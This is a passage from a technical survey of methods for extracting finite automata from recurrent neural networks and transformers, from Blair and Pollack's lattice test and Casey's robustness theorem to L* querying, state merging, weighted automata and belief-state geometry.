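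After $n$ rounds of splitting, two vectors are in the same group only if the network gives the same answer for every continuation of up to $n$ symbols. In a network that has learned the no-000 language, the rejecting group is the trap state D. The first round splits off state C, the accepting vectors that a single 0 sends to D. The second splits off state B, those that a 0 sends to C. The remaining vectors form state A, and no further splits are needed. Blair and Pollack prove that if the splitting stops, the resulting automaton agrees with the network on every string. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never stops.

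A computer cannot handle the continuous space exactly, so Blair and Pollack round each vector to the nearest point of a lattice. That forces the splitting to stop, and they compare the sizes of the automata at two resolutions. A regular network should give the same automaton at both, while a non-regular one should give a much larger automaton on the finer lattice. They trained networks with two state units on Tomita's lists, using the complete gradient and leaving out the empty string. These are the sizes when each network had just learned its training strings:

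| Tomita language | States, 200 × 200 lattice | States, 500 × 500 lattice | States in Tomita's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

With further training, the network for language 4 became regular by pass 400, with four states, and the one for language 6 by pass 600, with three. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 were still non-regular after 10,000 passes. Blair and Pollack located the change for language 4 between passes 371 and 372. The network already classified all its training strings correctly after pass 371, so the change could not be detected from its performance on them. At that point, the analysis on the finer lattice gave automata of up to 2,564 states. The next pass moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004, and the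 analysis then stopped after three steps with Tomita's four-state automaton.

The geometry of the vectors reveals little about the network for language 5. They are scattered with no obvious clusters, but the finer lattice gives only seven states. Blair and Pollack conclude that the network's language is regular and that the coarser lattice was too crude to show it. The splitting never separates vectors that behave alike, so all seven states are distinct, and the network had probably learned a regular language other than Tomita's.

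Some facts about a network can be established reliably even if it is non-regular. In the early rounds a group can have several successors, but if every path for a string ends in a rejecting group, the network must reject that string. From the first few rounds for language 2, Blair and Pollack could tell that the network rejects every string ending in 1 or in 110, and that it accepts all non-empty repetitions of 10.

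Blair and Pollack stress that the test provides strong empirical evidence, not proof. Comparing only two resolutions can also miss slow growth in the number of states. For the parentheses system, extraction gives nine states with $q = 200$ and ten with $q = 500$, which hardly suggests an infinite machine. The computation also grows quickly with network size, since 500 levels per neuron make 250,000 lattice points for two neurons and 125 million for three. Finally, the results come from networks trained on Tomita's very short lists of strings. Blair and Pollack suggest that a small network may fit such sparse data more easily with a non-regular language, and that fuller training sets might prevent this. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about networks trained on a thousand strings.

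They also question the habit of treating the automaton as better than the network. Their networks have only 17 adjustable numbers, which makes them about as compact as an automaton, and both generalise from the same finite data. If the network's language is not the intended one, a tidy automaton would hide that fact about the network.

### What robust computation requires

The main theoretical reply to Kolen was Mike Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996). It proved that a recurrent network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the minimal automaton for that computation. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, the region for each state must also have an interior, so it cannot consist of isolated points.

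"Robustly" means that the computation survives small amounts of noise in the state neurons. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues point out in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that this noise can represent rounding errors on a digital computer. The simplified neuron $x \mapsto \sigma(H(x - \tfrac12))$, started at 1, stays above 0.5 in exact arithmetic with either $H = 3$ or $H = 5$. With $H = 3$, subtracting 0.01 at every step pushes it below 0.5 at the ninth step. With $H = 5$, it settles near 0.855 and stays above 0.5 indefinitely under disturbances of up to 0.03 per step, so only this neuron holds its state robustly.

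Noise also rules out machines with infinitely many states. Each state needs a region large enough to absorb the noise, and a bounded space has room for only finitely many such regions. In the parentheses system, depths seven and eight are 0.004 apart, so noise of 0.01 makes them indistinguishable. Casey (1996) stated as a corollary that networks with noisy states can perform only finite-state computations. The published proof had a gap because it relied on steps in the proof of the main theorem that went beyond what the theorem stated. *Correction to Proof* (Casey, 1998) restated the theorem in the more general form and gave a correct proof of the corollary.

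For robust networks, the theorem answers both of Kolen's arguments in *Fool's Gold*. Nearby vectors within a region can diverge without invalidating the automaton, as long as each symbol takes them all to the same next region. The regions don't depend on the observer's choice, because the network's outputs for future strings determine them.

The theorem does not establish whether a particular trained network is robust, and many are not, judging by the drift that Zeng and colleagues observed. Networks built by hand can be robust. In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1994) prove that their construction matches its automaton on strings of any length if $H$ is large enough. For one 100-state automaton, the guarantee requires $H = 13.8$, more than twice the value at which errors on test strings vanished. They state that they do not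 claim a network can learn such a stable representation.

Tiňo and colleagues studied the intermediate case, in which a network is right on short strings and fails on long ones. The regions of its state space act like the states of an automaton at first, but degrade as the same symbol is repeated. Researchers can still extract the correct automaton from such a network. It describes the network's behaviour on short strings but does not show when the network will start to fail.

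### Training networks to have discrete states

Another response is to change the network so that an exact automaton must exist. Zeng and colleagues did this by adding a threshold that limits each neuron to two values. A network with $N$ neurons then has at most $2^N$ state vectors, so it is a finite automaton and can be read out without a grid. One of their networks for the no-000 language used six state vectors, and minimization reduced the resulting automaton to the correct four states.

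Das and Mozer's *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* presents DOLCE, a system in which the positions of the states develop during training. DOLCE assumes that the task has a finite set of true states and that each observed state vector is one of them plus random noise. It starts with more candidate states than it should need. After every symbol, it calculates each candidate's probability given the observed vector, then replaces the vector with the average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities. Early in training, the average blends several candidates, which keeps the calculation smooth enough for gradient descent. As the training error falls, so does the assumed noise, until the average is practically equal to the nearest candidate. A penalty in the training objective removes unneeded candidates.

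Das and Mozer compared two versions of DOLCE with an ordinary network, a network with fixed thresholds like that of Zeng and colleagues, and a network whose states they clustered only after training. For each Tomita language, they trained ten networks of each kind on 50 to 150 strings and tested them on 3,000 new ones. Both versions of DOLCE made fewer errors than the other three kinds.

Once training has made the states fully discrete, neither of the objections in *Fool's Gold* applies to these networks, because small differences between vectors disappear at every step and the states can be read directly. But the researcher is then assuming what extraction was supposed to find out. Kolen remarks that the clusters of Zeng and colleagues lie at the corners of the state space because the step function puts them there, much as a digital circuit "clusters" its states. He adds that efficient algorithms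 for learning regular languages already existed, so a network restricted to finite automata has to compete with them.

Omlin and Giles raise the practical objection that neither group shows its networks learn as easily as ordinary ones. Zeng and colleagues' networks did need more training passes. Das and Mozer restarted or replaced every run that failed to learn its training strings, so their error counts measure how well the successful networks generalise but not how often training failed.

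## Later methods for extracting automata from neural networks

Most later researchers changed the extraction method rather than the networks. Jacobsson reviewed the field in 2005 and, in his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified four steps common to these methods: divide the state vectors into groups, feed the network strings and record how its state moves between groups, build an automaton from the record, and minimize it. Dynamic state partitioning was the first such method and still the most widely used. Jacobsson also found that hardly anyone had compared the methods with each other, and that no study had measured an automaton's faithfulness separately from its accuracy.

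In the second step, a search that tries every symbol from every group always gives a complete automaton, but it also explores states the network never enters on realistic strings. Recording the network's states on a sample of strings avoids this, but two vectors in the same group may then lead to different groups on the same symbol.

### Splitting only the ambiguous states

Jacobsson's own algorithm, CrySSMEx, uses these conflicts to decide where to divide the state space. It works from a fixed record of the network's behaviour:

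1. Put all the state vectors into one group.
2. Build a machine from the record. If a symbol leads from one group to several others, give each arc its observed probability.
3. Split the groups whose output or next group is ambiguous.
4. Merge groups that the record gives no reason to keep apart.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing is ambiguous.

Watrous and Kuhn had already split and merged states in response to conflicts, but Jacobsson considers their splitting procedure vague and suspects it needed help from the user. CrySSMEx runs without such help and has no equivalent of the quantization level $q$.

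He tested it on 100 networks with two state neurons that predicted symbols in strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, for $n$ up to 10. Every network yielded a machine with 11 states, the number needed to count from 0 to 10. Extraction with a uniform grid typically needed at least 40 × 40 cells to reproduce a network's behaviour, and it produced machines with 25 to 70 states.

CrySSMEx also extracted a 19-state machine from a network with 1,000 state neurons, for which even $q = 2$ would give $2^{1000}$ cells. That network had small random weights, which make a network forget all but its recent input, so the result shows that the algorithm can handle many neurons but not that it can handle complicated behaviour. On a chaotic system, CrySSMEx kept splitting states indefinitely. The number of states grew exponentially, but the machine predicted the system correctly for only slightly longer.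 This growth at least makes the failure visible, whereas dynamic state partitioning would reduce Kolen's number-doubling map to a one-state machine that shows no sign of a problem.

The finished machine matches the network only on the recorded behaviour, and an unfinished machine may not match even that. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied the algorithm to a network that predicted the next word of a sentence. The network made no grammatical errors on the 200 test sentences, but after the first round of splitting, the machine had a 4% chance of wrongly predicting the end of the sentence after the word "woman".

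### A return to second-order networks

Wang, Zhang, Ororbia, Giles and colleagues (2017) returned to second-order networks and the Tomita languages in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They grouped the state vectors by $k$-means clustering, as Zeng and colleagues had done. When vectors in one group led to different groups on the same symbol, they kept only the most frequent transition.

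For each language, they trained ten networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, giving each network a different random start vector. They then ran 13 extractions per network, with the number of clusters $K$ ranging from 3 to 15. An extraction succeeded if the automaton correctly classified every test string in the same length range. The success rate was 100% for language 1, 50% for language 3 and 75% on average over the seven languages.

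The experiment's design made some failures unavoidable, because three or four clusters are too few for language 3. The minimal automaton for that language has five states, and the ones Wang and colleagues extracted had six because the training data contained no strings shorter than three symbols. Larger numbers of clusters $K$ gave much better results, though for language 3 the results also depended on the size of the network. With more than ten state neurons, nearly every $K$ from 6 to 20 gave the correct automaton, but with eight neurons none did.

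Languages 5 and 6 were slow to learn. Changing any one symbol of a string in language 5 takes it out of the language, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why training took so long. They also compared networks and automata at different stages of training on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols:

| Language | Passes through the training data | Network errors | Automaton errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8,451 | 99,771 |
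| 3 | 20 | 53 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 28,179 | 0 |
| 5 | 630 | 7,953 | 8,035 |
| 5 | 640 | 0 | 0 |

The automaton in the third row scores perfectly but disagrees with its network on 28% of the strings. Its perfect score also means little, because only about six in 100 million strings of 200 symbols avoid 000, as language 4 requires, and Wang and colleagues kept positive and negative strings in their natural proportions. Their test therefore contained practically no positive strings for language 4, and an automaton that rejected everything would have scored just as well. They note that negative strings become more common with length, and use this to explain why some incorrect automata outperformed small networks on long strings.

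Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each start vector, and extraction succeeded whichever vector they used. They present this result as an answer to Kolen, but Kolen's objection was that nearby vectors within one network can drift apart, which their experiment does not test.

### Querying the network

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead learned the automaton by querying the network. They adapted L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown regular language from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it is not, returns a string that the automaton misclassifies.

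Suppose a network has learned the no-000 language perfectly. The empty string, 0 and 1 are all accepted, so L\* first proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The counterexample 000 shows that this is wrong. L\* then takes endings from the counterexample and tests what happens when they follow different beginnings:

| Beginning | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
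| (none) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

Beginnings with different rows must belong to different states. Adding another symbol to any of these four produces rows that are already in the table, so L\* proposes a four-state automaton, which is correct. Like Blair and Pollack's test, this method distinguishes states by what can follow them rather than by the distance between vectors.

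Running a string through the network answers a membership query. An equivalence query is much harder because nobody can check every string. Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a second automaton, extracted from the network by breadth-first search over a partition of its state vectors. They compare this abstraction with the automaton from L\*. If the two classify a string differently, the network's classification shows which one is wrong. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample for L\*. If the abstraction is wrong, its partition is too coarse and the algorithm splits a cell.

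In the four-neuron network with $H = 1$, for example, the start vector and the vector after 0001 share a cell at $q = 2$, but they represent different states because the network classifies them differently after the ending 00. The method of Weiss and colleagues would split that cell once L\* had distinguished the two states.

This largely removes the need to choose $q$. The partition starts as a single cell, and every split requires two strings that the network treats differently. The first split still needs a setting because it deliberately creates many cells to keep the search from stopping too early, but Weiss and colleagues used the same value throughout. Because L\* always proposes a minimal automaton, every state in the result reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour.

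They tested the method on two widely used kinds of recurrent network, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). It recovered all seven Tomita languages from GRUs with a hidden size of 100, taking under two seconds for each. They also trained networks on 54 random regular languages, and the extraction finished with exactly the target language in 36 cases. A grid with $q = 2$ could not produce a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds for the GRUs trained on ten-state languages, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

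The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had 100% accuracy on its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but extraction showed within seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. However, no small automaton described this network. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy was close to chance.

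Agreement between the abstraction and the L\* automaton does not prove that either matches the network. Both can be wrong about the same strings, and in one LSTM experiment the method ended with a two-state automaton that described the network poorly. Non-regular languages cause a different problem. For networks trained on balanced parentheses, each new counterexample increased the nesting depth the automaton could handle by one, until time ran out at depth eight. With random test strings in place of the abstraction, the automaton reached only depth two or three.

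### Merging the branches of a tree

Equivalence queries can require a lot of computation. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) avoid them by working from a fixed sample of strings. They first build a tree with a separate state for every prefix of every sampled string, and label each state by whether the network accepts that prefix. The tree reproduces the network's outputs on the sample but cannot accept any other string. They then merge two states if both have the same label and their state vectors point in nearly the same direction. Merging a state with one of its descendants creates a loop, which lets the automaton handle strings of any length. Finally, they minimize the automaton using a standard method.

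Jacobsson describes a similar method from 1994, in which Alquézar and Sanfeliu repeatedly merged the two closest states of a prefix tree until the next merge would have contradicted the data.

Merrill and Tsilivis trained first-order networks with 100 state neurons on 100,000 strings per language. They gave the networks the correct answer after every symbol, not just at the end, which is far more information than the networks of 1992 received. A tree built from 300 short strings was enough to recover the correct automaton for Tomita languages 1 to 6 in every run. For language 7, the automata agreed with the network on 99.62% of test strings on average, and three of five were exactly right. Extraction by $k$-means did equally well on the first six languages but reached only 57.35% on the seventh.

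Merrill and Tsilivis conclude that the automata they extracted are faithful to the networks. But all their networks had reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings, so an automaton that matched the language also matched the network. The experiment can't show whether the method would reproduce a network's mistakes.

More surprisingly, Merrill and Tsilivis found that extraction from a network for language 6 needed far fewer strings after 20 passes through the data than after two, even though the network was already perfect on the test strings after two. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued. They suggest that further training pulls together vectors that represent the same state. Blair and Pollack had seen a related change in 1997, when some of their networks became regular only after fitting their training strings.

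*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of merging to study how a network learns parity. It treats state vectors as one state once they overlap too closely to tell apart. If enough of them overlap, every symbol leads to a state that already exists, and the merged states form a finite automaton with the same outputs as the network.

### Multiplicative weights without the sigmoid

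Without the sigmoid, a second-order network can be translated exactly into a weighted automaton, a machine whose arcs carry numbers. The automaton computes a string's value by multiplying the numbers along each path for that string and adding the products. The network does the same calculation with matrices. For each symbol $k$, the weights $W_{ijk}$ form a matrix $A_k$, and the network reads a string by multiplying its state vector by one matrix per symbol.

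In *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018) proved that any weighted automaton with $n$ states is equivalent to a linear second-order network with $n$ state neurons. The converse holds when each symbol has its own input neuron. Extracting the automaton requires no grid or clustering, because its weights are the network's weights.

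The no-000 language needs only three neurons, A, B and C, with the start vector (1, 0, 0). A 0 moves A's value to B and B's to C, and discards C's. A 1 adds all three values and puts the result in A. The output is the sum of the three. Three 0s in a row turn the vector into (0, 0, 0), where it stays, so the zero vector is the trap state. The output is exactly 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. But there is no sigmoid to correct small disturbances, so they accumulate over a long run of 1s.

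A table like the one L\* builds, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, gives the number of neurons. L\* counts the table's four different rows. A weighted automaton needs only as many states as the table's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rank is three, because the row for 000 is all zeros. Rabusseau and colleagues used this connection to give the first learning algorithm for linear second-order networks that provably recovers the right network from enough data.

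However, a weighted automaton is not necessarily a finite automaton in the sense used in the earlier experiments. Even a single linear neuron can take infinitely many values, as the state does in Pollack's parentheses example. The translation is exact, but it does not turn the network into a small diagram that someone can follow state by state.

The multiplicative update also reappeared in networks built for other purposes. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the 1990 equation without its sigmoid and credit earlier versions to several groups, including Sutskever and colleagues in 2011. The full set of weights grows quickly, with 300,000 for 100 state neurons and 30 input neurons. The 2011 network kept the number down by building each weight from a sum of products:

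$$W_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{kr}$$

With $R = 100$, this takes 23,000 numbers.

Ebrahimi and Memisevic compare this update with state-space models, a family of recurrent networks whose linear updates allow fast parallel training. In recent models such as Mamba, the matrix that updates the state depends on the current input, as it does in a second-order network. But Mamba's matrices are diagonal with positive entries, so each state neuron is only multiplied by positive numbers. Computing parity requires a sign change at every 1, which such a matrix can't provide.

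Negative entries make parity possible, but diagonal matrices give the same product in any order. A purely multiplicative network with diagonal matrices therefore ends in the same state after 00100 and 00010, although only the second string contains 000. Full matrices can represent any finite automaton. Ebrahimi and Memisevic also found that learning works better without additive terms, which the 1990 equation also lacked.

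Other work on state-space models uses much the same construction. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) shows how to write any finite automaton into such a model by giving each state its own direction and each symbol a matrix that moves every state to its successor. With one neuron per state, these matrices contain a 1 for each arc and 0 elsewhere, much like the $+H$ and $-H$ weights in the hand-built network. The model in *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) learns between 5 and 20 full matrices and mixes them in proportions that depend on the input. Its average accuracy was nearly perfect on every automaton tested, including on strings longer than those in training.

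These resemblances are not evidence that the later designs derive from the networks of Giles and colleagues. The older name is also still used in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026), which defines second-order networks by the product of state and input.

### Transformers and belief states

Transformers have no state vector that passes from one symbol to the next; each position can draw on all the earlier ones. Membership queries still work, but the abstraction that Weiss and colleagues use for equivalence queries needs state vectors to partition. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* uses the activations just before the final output layer instead, and treats the whole computation from the string to those activations as one transition. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) also models the transformer as an automaton with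 continuous states and then applies L\*. It describes the resulting transitions as a simulation, not as the way the transformer processes the string. So even an automaton that accepts exactly the same strings as a transformer may compute the result quite differently.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, gives the model something closer to a recurrent state, because it can read each step when it computes the next. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) looked for the components that update this state on problems made of successive state changes. It used activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from a different problem and checks whether the answer changes. The first feed-forward layer, at the position of the current input, and several late feed-forward layers, at the last position,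 mattered most at every step. This locates the transition function inside the network, which none of the query methods attempt.

The models in that study also performed well on problems unlike their training data. But Ebrahimi and Memisevic report that transformers fail to track states on sequences longer than those in training, even with chain of thought. Locating a mechanism in one trained model is therefore weak evidence about how others behave.

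For some tasks, a finite automaton is the wrong thing to look for. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer to predict the output of a random process with three hidden states. An observer who sees only the output can't be sure which state the process is in, and can best summarize the evidence as a belief state, which is a list of three probabilities, one per hidden state. After each new symbol, the observer multiplies the list by that symbol's matrix and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Apart from the rescaling, a linear second-order network updates its state in the same way.

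The possible belief states for this process form a fractal inside a triangle. The study found a two-dimensional projection of the transformer's activations that closely reproduced the fractal. It drew on computational mechanics, as Blair and Pollack had. Pollack had taken the fractals in his networks as a sign that the networks had not settled into a finite set of states. For this process, the fractal is the correct structure, and an extraction method that sorted the activations into finitely many groups would discard differences in probability that the transformer needs for its predictions.
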